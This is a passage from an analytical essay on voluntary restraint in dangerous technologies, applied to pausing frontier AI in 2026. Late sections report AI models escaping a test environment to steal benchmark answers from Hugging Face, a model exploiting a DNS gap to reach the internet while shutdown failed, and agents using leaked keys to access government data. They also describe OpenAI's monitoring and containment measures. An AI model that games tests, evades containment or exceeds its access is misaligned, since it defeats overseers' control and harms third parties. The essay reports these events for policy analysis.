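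Another problem is that developers can continue their research while staying below the limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's point that labs could spend the time finding better ways to train. For this reason, Stein-Perlman argued that developers should cap computing power or delay deploying new models instead of limiting what a model can do. A developer that stayed just below 0.70 for a year while improving its methods might be able to reach 0.60 within weeks of leaving. Even if its rivals could confirm every month that it was keeping its promise, they would still have reason to fear how quickly it could advance once it stopped.

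## Have other risky technologies been held back without binding agreements?

Fear of what a rival might do when a limit ends has some basis in history. In 1961 the Soviet Union ended a voluntary halt to nuclear testing with its largest series of tests up to then. Other voluntary halts ended quietly, and a few have lasted for decades. The halts differed in how many people could have broken them, what those people stood to gain, and what happened to anyone who did.

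### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumors into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, her teacher on a summer course, heard about the plan and urged Berg to stop it. Berg saw no real danger at first, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that he held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

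One laboratory's caution was not enough, because by 1974 other scientists were asking for the materials to do the same tumor-virus experiment. Berg told a reporter he was "really shocked" (Time's *DOOMSDAY*). That July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. The deferral would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading, and an international meeting early the next year would review progress. The signatories admitted that they were worried about a potential risk and had little data, and that some worthwhile experiments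 might never happen.

Several groups could have broken the moratorium, and a scientist who did might have made an important discovery. Berg later wrote that it was nonetheless "universally observed" (Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*). He organised the moratorium, so he had an interest in saying it held, and the National Library of Medicine uses the same two words, so it may not be an independent source. But Yi, who is critical of the scientists involved, describes breaches only of the rules that came later.

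The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued these guidelines in July 1976. Riskier experiments required more precautions, ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on the way out. For some experiments, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

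Scientists complied partly because they shared the worry and partly because their colleagues were watching. Congress never passed a law on the subject, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of this research and could withhold its money. Berg said scientists also complied because they preferred to write the rules before somebody else did.

Foreign scientists had reason to be suspicious, because the Americans were ahead. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, recalled a colleague's complaint that the Americans were setting up "a closed shop", where they would keep exploring the technique while a moratorium kept others out. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how Europeans came to take part anyway. An American biologist presented the recommendations at a meeting in Belgium two months before they were published, and those present generally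 agreed with them. Berg then asked two Europeans to help organise the conference, because he thought a meeting run only by Americans would have little influence abroad. A European association of molecular biologists co-sponsored the conference.

The rules came under more strain as the technique became valuable. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the July letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a ring of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, they kept working with the resulting clones before eventually destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the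 young scientists it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the rules by building an insulin gene from chemicals, since the guidelines were aimed at natural DNA.

By late 1978 the NIH was relaxing its guidelines, as scientists had found the danger smaller than they had feared. So the moratorium was never tested by a long period in which the forbidden experiments were both dangerous and profitable.

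### The flu researchers' pause

Influenza researchers made a similar promise in 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December 2011, an American government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that might help someone make a weapon. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced in both journals that they would stop research that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They said they would stop for 60 days but stopped for a year.

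Few laboratories had the containment equipment and skill to do this work, and most of them relied on public money. Nobody stood to earn much by continuing. The two leading teams had already done the experiments that mattered most to them and published the results in May and June, so they gave up less by stopping than a laboratory that had hoped to catch up did.

The pause ended in January 2013, when 40 researchers declared that its aims had been met. Researchers with American funding had to wait for new government rules, which followed within weeks. Many critics still thought the experiments were too dangerous, but they had no say in when the pause ended. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and it did not lift that pause until December 2017.

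The researchers probably held back to protect their field's reputation and to keep governments from imposing something worse. Those motives sustained the pause for a year, while officials and journalists were paying attention. The disagreement about risk remained, and the people with the most to gain from the research decided when it was safe to resume.

### Gene-edited babies

Editing the genes of a human embryo changes every cell of the resulting child, and the child can pass the changes on. The tool CRISPR made such editing cheap enough for many laboratories to attempt. *Trust in Science* compares scientists' response in 2015 to Berg's, since they again published appeals and then held a conference. The organisers of that conference, which met in Washington in December, said it would be irresponsible to create such a child until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society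 broadly agreed that it was appropriate.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. The scientific consensus on such editing was still "not yet", as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* puts it, and colleagues around the world condemned him. His university dismissed him. In December 2019, after a third edited child had been born, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000.

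The norm survived, and no other scientist is publicly known to have brought an edited embryo to birth. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, Russia's health ministry called it premature. Grace treats human genetic modification as a notable case of restraint because countries have barely pursued it, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

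No treaty binds the United States, China and Russia to one another on heritable human genome editing, and each has discouraged it separately. Some other countries are bound by the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a European treaty that forbids the practice in the roughly 30 countries that have ratified it. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy banned it.

Restraint in heritable embryo editing is the best evidence that many capable parties can hold back, because thousands of fertility clinics and laboratories have much of the necessary equipment. But most of them have had little to gain from it. Parents who carry a serious genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by having a clinic test their embryos and choose a healthy one, and a doctor who edited an embryo would risk prison to offer them something less safe. The temptation may be growing. In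 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study heritable editing. In May of that year, several associations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

He Jiankui's breach harmed at most a few children and their families, and governments could respond before anyone else copied him. A norm can last for decades despite occasional breaches if each one does limited damage.

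### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that the natural predators of bacteria might be unable to eat it. It could then cause fatal infections and spread almost without limit. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed they would be safe, and that funders not support attempts to make them.

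Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror life, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project. Scientists continued the discussion at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. No laboratory is publicly known to be building a mirror bacterium.

This is close to Grace's example of people not eating sand, because an organism that could kill anyone would endanger the people who made it, and they would gain little from making it. Mirror versions of single molecules may make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make many of these without a living cell. Researchers disagree more about intermediate steps, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome would make such drugs easier to produce, but it would also bring a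 mirror bacterium closer.

When the warning was published, its signatories thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Agreeing therefore required little sacrifice, and nobody has yet had to turn down something they could build.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

Physicists tried to withhold results on nuclear chain reactions in 1939 and failed within about two months. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about such a reaction for years. If a uranium nucleus releases more than one neutron when it splits, each neutron can split another nucleus, and the process might power a bomb. On 2 February he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led a rival team in Paris. Their surviving letters and cables show that he was tentative. He wrote that American physicists were discussing whether to withhold results, and that he would cable if they decided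 to.

Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. Fermi said he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy, according to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret*. No cable came, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing and asked their journal to delay their papers. Fermi now thought there was no secret left. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to withhold his too, because they could read his work while he could not read theirs.

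On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a better plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the submission date proved who had made each discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The plan protected the scientists' credit, which was most of what they stood to lose by waiting. Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

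Joliot's team cabled back on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but had come too late, because an American news service had already reported related work in February. Szilard answered that the reported work was harmless and that the Washington group had promised to cooperate. Joliot still favored publishing. In a letter later that month, he said he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would work only if it included every laboratory that might take up the question.

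In Granovetter's terms, Joliot had the highest possible threshold, since he would hold back only if everyone else did. The French later told Weart that Joliot also believed in open science, that they needed to be first to raise money for nuclear power, and that they thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing.

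The French also overestimated the competition, believing that scientists everywhere were working on fission neutrons when only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. A promise between the two laboratories might have kept the result of that experiment private for a while, though both sides doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. In April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons released in fission, and the same month two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

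After war began, physicists adopted the secrecy that Szilard had failed to secure. The French team published for the last time in about September 1939, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, and then worked in secret with its government. Physicists in the United States censored themselves, and did so fairly completely by the summer of 1940. They withheld the finding that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor, which mattered because German scientists had wrongly concluded that it could not. They also withheld the idea that a reactor could make plutonium.

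Even successful secrecy revealed that there was something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 without signing anything. In August, President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The year would start on 31 October, when negotiations on a test ban were due to open. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November and then stopped too.

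Each of the three countries could gain a military advantage by testing, but each also wanted to respond to public alarm about radioactive fallout and avoid being blamed for wrecking the talks. Large explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect, so no country could resume them secretly. During the pause, American scientists at Los Alamos ran dozens of experiments that were too small to count as tests, in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT.

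The promise not to test nuclear weapons had weakened well before anyone broke it. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he said he would give notice first. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union could then argue that it was holding back while the Western alliance was still testing.

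On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and more than 50 in a little over two months, including the largest ever built. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test, but was not ready to begin a major series in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy complained that the Soviets had prepared in secret while they were negotiating.

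The moratorium had lasted 34 months. Other countries could see a test within hours, but they had not seen the months of preparation behind it. An AI developer could prepare during a pause in a similar way. The negotiations eventually succeeded in 1963, when the three countries signed a treaty that banned every test except those underground, where fallout was smallest and cheating was hardest to detect.

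### Two unilateral steps

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, and he asked for nothing in return. His advisers thought that these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. On that view, the United States was better off without biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

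The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972. The treaty took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). In the meantime the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared civilian but developed weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

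Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, found that many Soviet officials had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were continuing in secret. A rival may therefore ignore restraint that it cannot check. Still, American restraint outlasted the Soviet cheating, because it had never depended on what the Soviet Union did. The scientists' informal moratorium of 1974 was also kept far better than this treaty, though a government at the height of the Cold War thought it had much more to gain from breaking its commitment than a biologist did.

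The Soviet Union responded in kind to a later unilateral step by the United States. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and its warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, take short-range nuclear weapons off ships, and stand down bombers on constant alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the cuts for Russia.

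Each side withdrew thousands of weapons with no treaty and no inspections, though American officials later complained that Russia had not fully kept its word. The withdrawals worked as well as they did because neither country wanted these weapons much. The Cold War had ended, and both feared that someone might steal a warhead as the Soviet Union broke up. The United States also kept thousands of long-range weapons, so it would have lost little if Gorbachev had refused. Similarly, an AI developer could start more safely by delaying a model it doesn't need to release soon than by stopping its most important training run.

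### How often do people resist a valuable technology?

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks beyond the famous cases for situations in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would mostly fall on others. This demanding definition suits AI because it excludes people who were only protecting themselves. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work.

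AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* reported investigations of three cases as of October 2023. Deliberately cooling the planet, a form of geoengineering, could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even small experiments. Some countries have given up nuclear power, losing $1–10 billion a year and thousands of lives. Drug companies did not deliberately infect volunteers to test covid vaccines faster, although AI Impacts estimates that doing so might have saved at least 100,000 lives and $1 trillion.

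The main lesson of AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* is that social norms can be very strong, especially when people also consider it shameful to break a regulation. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics might lose its standing among doctors and even go out of business. Such norms can also collapse quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold in two years.

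The figures overstate the temptation for any one party, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Cheap cooling would benefit the whole world, but no company could charge everyone who benefited, and Pfizer would not have collected the value of every life an earlier vaccine saved. Each party's temptation may have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. Laws and official review boards also enforced much of the restraint, so these cases mostly show separate countries arriving at similar rules, rather than companies holding back voluntarily.

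In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists a wider range of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. His full list had about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more investigation. These are cases that someone happened to document, and the reasons range from fear and treaty commitments to cost, bureaucratic infighting and inventors' mistaken belief that Parliament had banned mechanised sawmills.

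Neither collection shows how often people resist temptation, because both include only cases where somebody held back. Restraint is also hard to notice. A weapon that someone built appears in histories of its period, but one that a committee rejected may be recorded only in a memo. Suppose people faced 100 dangerous and tempting technologies and held back from half. If historians know about 90% of those that people built and 20% of those they didn't, the record contains 45 that were built and 10 that weren't. Restraint would seem to happen 18% of the time instead of 50%. The same problem affects AI. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) points out that outsiders can see little of companies' decisions about whether to build a system at all.

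Restraint also looks more common than it is because some of the technologies on these lists may not have been worth building. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers' preference for petrol cars, which they saw as more masculine and better for touring, but the electric cars' batteries were also poor. Valuable ideas can also go undeveloped for years when nobody opposes them. Grace mentions that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. That delay wasn't restraint, but it is evidence against the idea that economic pressure quickly drives every valuable technology forward.

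Maas warns against the opposite mistake of assuming in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked. We can't tell precisely how far the two problems offset each other, so the lists show that restraint is possible and has many causes, but not how likely it is.

### What the successes share, and how AI compares

| Case | Who could have gone ahead | What they stood to gain | What held them back | How long it lasted and what ended it |
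|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Several laboratories | Discoveries, later profits | Shared worry, colleagues, funders | Seven months, then agreed guidelines |
| H5N1 research, 2012–13 | A few laboratories | Discoveries | Reputation, fear of regulation | One year, ended by the researchers |
| Heritable gene editing, since 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | Fame, so far little profit | Stigma, separate national laws | Continuing, despite He's breach in 2018 |
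| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Nobody yet | Little | Danger to everyone, including the makers | Continuing, but untested |
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Two leading teams | Credit, funding | Fear of a German bomb | About two months, until Joliot declined |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three powers, then France | Military advantage | Public opinion, hope of a treaty | 34 months, until Soviet tests |
| Biological weapons, since 1969 | United States, Soviet Union | Military advantage, little for the US | American self-interest | Continuing in the US, never matched by the Soviets |
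| Short-range nuclear weapons, since 1991 | United States, Soviet Union | Little | Fear of theft, the other side's cuts | Largely lasted, but unverified |

Restraint has depended more on what the parties stood to gain than on how many of them there were. Thousands of laboratories and clinics have mostly left human embryos alone, while two physics teams failed to keep a secret and three governments failed to keep a moratorium. In every case that held, going ahead offered little money or military advantage at the time, and biologists' compliance slipped once they stood to gain from producing insulin.

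In this respect, AI looks much more like the cases where restraint failed. Frontier developers already sell what they would have to hold back, and governments want it for their armed forces. Maas noted that technologies have been easier to abandon when they required years of work with an uncertain reward and no profitable products along the way. AI differs because companies can sell nearly every improvement they make.

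Holding back is easier in AI because few developers can work at the frontier, and they know one another. Joliot misjudged how many rivals he had. AI companies are unlikely to make that mistake about the leading American developers, though they may make it about a secret state project. The small number of developers helps less if the technology spreads quickly. A norm that one person breaks every ten years has worked tolerably well for gene editing, but might not be good enough for AI, where one dangerous model could cause a disaster.

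A large data center is hard to hide, like an atmospheric nuclear test, but outsiders cannot easily tell what its chips are doing. Research on better methods is about as easy to conceal as the Soviet preparations for nuclear testing in 1961. Funders monitored recombinant DNA and H5N1 research because scientists had to describe their experiments to get money. AI companies' investors have much less reason to monitor research.

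The field's leaders also raised the alarm themselves, as Berg and his colleagues did. Berg thought this won the public's trust and was the main reason Asilomar succeeded. But he doubted that the same approach would work on later controversies in biology, partly because economic self-interest complicated so many of them. Cohen and Boyer could sign the moratorium in July 1974 and apply for a patent that November because the moratorium did not cover most uses of their technique. An AI company that agreed not to train its next model, by contrast, would be giving up what its investors had paid for.

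## Have AI companies slowed down without being forced to?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The institute wanted labs and independent experts to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and that governments should impose one if the labs didn't agree quickly.

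More than 30,000 people eventually signed. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's best-known textbook; and Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company that month. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Two months later all three signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which did not require them to do anything.

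No lab stopped. As Felstead explained, none could be confident that the others would follow. The proposed limit would also have restricted OpenAI more than its rivals, which had not released a model as strong as GPT-4 and could have spent the six months catching up without breaking the pause. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so a pledge might have changed little for the company, but he thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The labs had little other reason to stop, since they had made no promise that critics could hold them to, no leading company had paused first, and nobody was threatening to penalise a lab for carrying on.

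Amodei gave a different reason in September 2026. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the labs would not have known what to do with the time. The models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about technical research but a weaker objection to the letter, which asked for shared rules and outside audits. Companies could have started on those in 2023, and Amodei was still asking for common safety standards three years later.

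### The July statement

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies had come to share the signatories' worry. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking. On 28 July, employees of the competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to "support an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer were among those who signed it.

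If the statement worked at all, it did so by creating common knowledge, which was John Schulman's reason for signing. He also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. Most of the other published comments were more pessimistic about what companies could do by themselves. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

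The government had already shown that it could hold models back with existing tools. Nolan reported that during the previous two months, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had been forced to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. This was not restraint, because the companies had no choice. But Anthropic's suspension kept its two models from customers for longer than most of the voluntary delays that followed, and all of this happened without any agreement between the companies.

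### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI was the first to slow down voluntarily. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

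Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown and gave both Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons. Right after the attack, OpenAI had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that engineers had not yet moved to more secure systems. Other research and work on customer products continued.

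OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack. The new monitoring will probably cost far more over time. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a job that runs a model on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more.

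Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Afterward, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tool use by a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. The system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

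Self-interest explains much of this. A company whose models break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and may lose control of its own systems, whatever its rivals do. In Grace's terms, OpenAI had found a specific activity too dangerous to continue even if everyone else did. OpenAI played down this motive. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although its own post listed the attack first.

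OpenAI's written promise to halt development at its highest risk level also seems to have influenced its decision, since critics were already asking whether the models in the Hugging Face attack had reached that level. No other developer has publicly come as close to keeping a written promise to stop. But OpenAI slowed Astra's development without stopping it completely, because some training and evaluations already met the new security standard. The delay was also short, and OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, five weeks after the first announcement.

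Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted other companies to copy the pause. He told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate this sort of pacing across labs and countries. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until there were shared safety standards. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

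*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 11 September 2026) reported that Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs at an OpenAI staff meeting. It also reported that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. That gives some reason for suspicion, since a company in that position might want to train less anyway. But a shortage doesn't explain the August measures well. Pausing training frees chips for customers, but the monitoring OpenAI adopted permanently takes up many of them.

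### 12 September, hour by hour

The next day the leaders of four competing developers said publicly that AI should advance more slowly. Berkowitz gives the times.

| Time (US Eastern) | Person | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| About 11:00 | Elon Musk, SpaceX's AI business | Quoted the essay on X and added "Dario is right" |
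| 12:30 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" |
| 19:00 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed working through |
| Late evening | David Sacks, investor and former Trump official | Dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government |

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, although the Hugging Face attack had done little damage, he thought a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He believed even one or two extra years could greatly reduce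 the danger if researchers spent them on alignment.

His plan had three steps, not necessarily in strict order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators to check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trained its models. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

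Anthropic committed only to the first step, admitting evaluators. Evaluators can make a slowdown believable, but a company can admit them and still develop at full speed. None of the other three leaders committed to anything specific that day or said how much development should slow, when, or how anyone would measure it.

Imitation and public pressure both help explain why the leaders agreed so quickly. Coxon's resignation had made AI risk a national story that week, and members of Congress were pleading with the House speaker to keep them in session to deal with it. After Amodei spoke and Musk agreed, Altman and Hassabis would have stood out if they had stayed silent. Musk's endorsement was the most surprising because he had kept out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, though he was the only one of the four who had signed the 2023 letter. Meta did not speak up, although its chief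 scientist had signed the July statement.

Sacks wrote that if the companies didn't slow down voluntarily, people would know that their promises were either another attempt at regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for instance by getting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

### The second pause

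OpenAI stopped training again eight days later, this time because of an accident. On 20 September, an internal research model was trying to answer a question in an environment that was supposed to be offline. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot.

The monitoring that OpenAI had introduced in August raised an alert within 15 minutes, half the time the company had allowed itself, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

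OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened and planned a new one with more work on alignment. ChatGPT and the service for software developers continued as usual, so customers noticed nothing. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, five days after it began. The same day, it disclosed other incidents, including agents that had used keys found online to get data from the Census Bureau.

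Three days later, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The company also had to fix a leak and repair its reputation. Altman had publicly called for a slowdown two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had lost control of another model that same month, so it could have expected worse than bad headlines if it had released a doubtful one.

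OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with no internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It also began a campaign to find weaknesses in its own research systems. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI had decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to restart, much as the flu researchers did in 2013.

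### The White House Accord

OpenAI, four of its rivals and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused. The accord's four layers of oversight include internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

The accord sets no penalties, so a signatory that skipped an audit would break its word to the president but not the law. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) therefore describes it accurately. Skipping an audit could still have consequences, because the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules. A company that kept its promises could argue that such rules were unnecessary.

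Companies found it easier to agree to audits than to slow down. Meta signed the accord, although it had not joined the four leaders on 12 September. Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down, also signed. The signatories could meet every term of the accord without delaying any training runs.

### The steps companies took in the autumn

In October, OpenAI called for pacing AI development through both collective action by the labs and government measures to change their incentives. It promised concrete proposals "soon" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which deals mainly with cyber defence. Pachocki raised the idea of common limits in November, but this was still not a specific proposal.

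In his second essay, published in November, Amodei asked for legislation based on five principles. Three concern oversight: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two concern speed: limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader effort to pace frontier AI development. He still thought that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

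Amodei described several of Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and hoped to formalise them over time. The company had begun working with embedded evaluators, as he had promised in September. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic gave outsiders their best view yet of how fast a frontier developer was progressing. These steps fit his idea of a race to the top.

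OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company's practice had changed since the summer. The post covers research, internal use and public release. Frontier training runs offline and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. A halt order now stops a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In September, this took two and a half hours. OpenAI also monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

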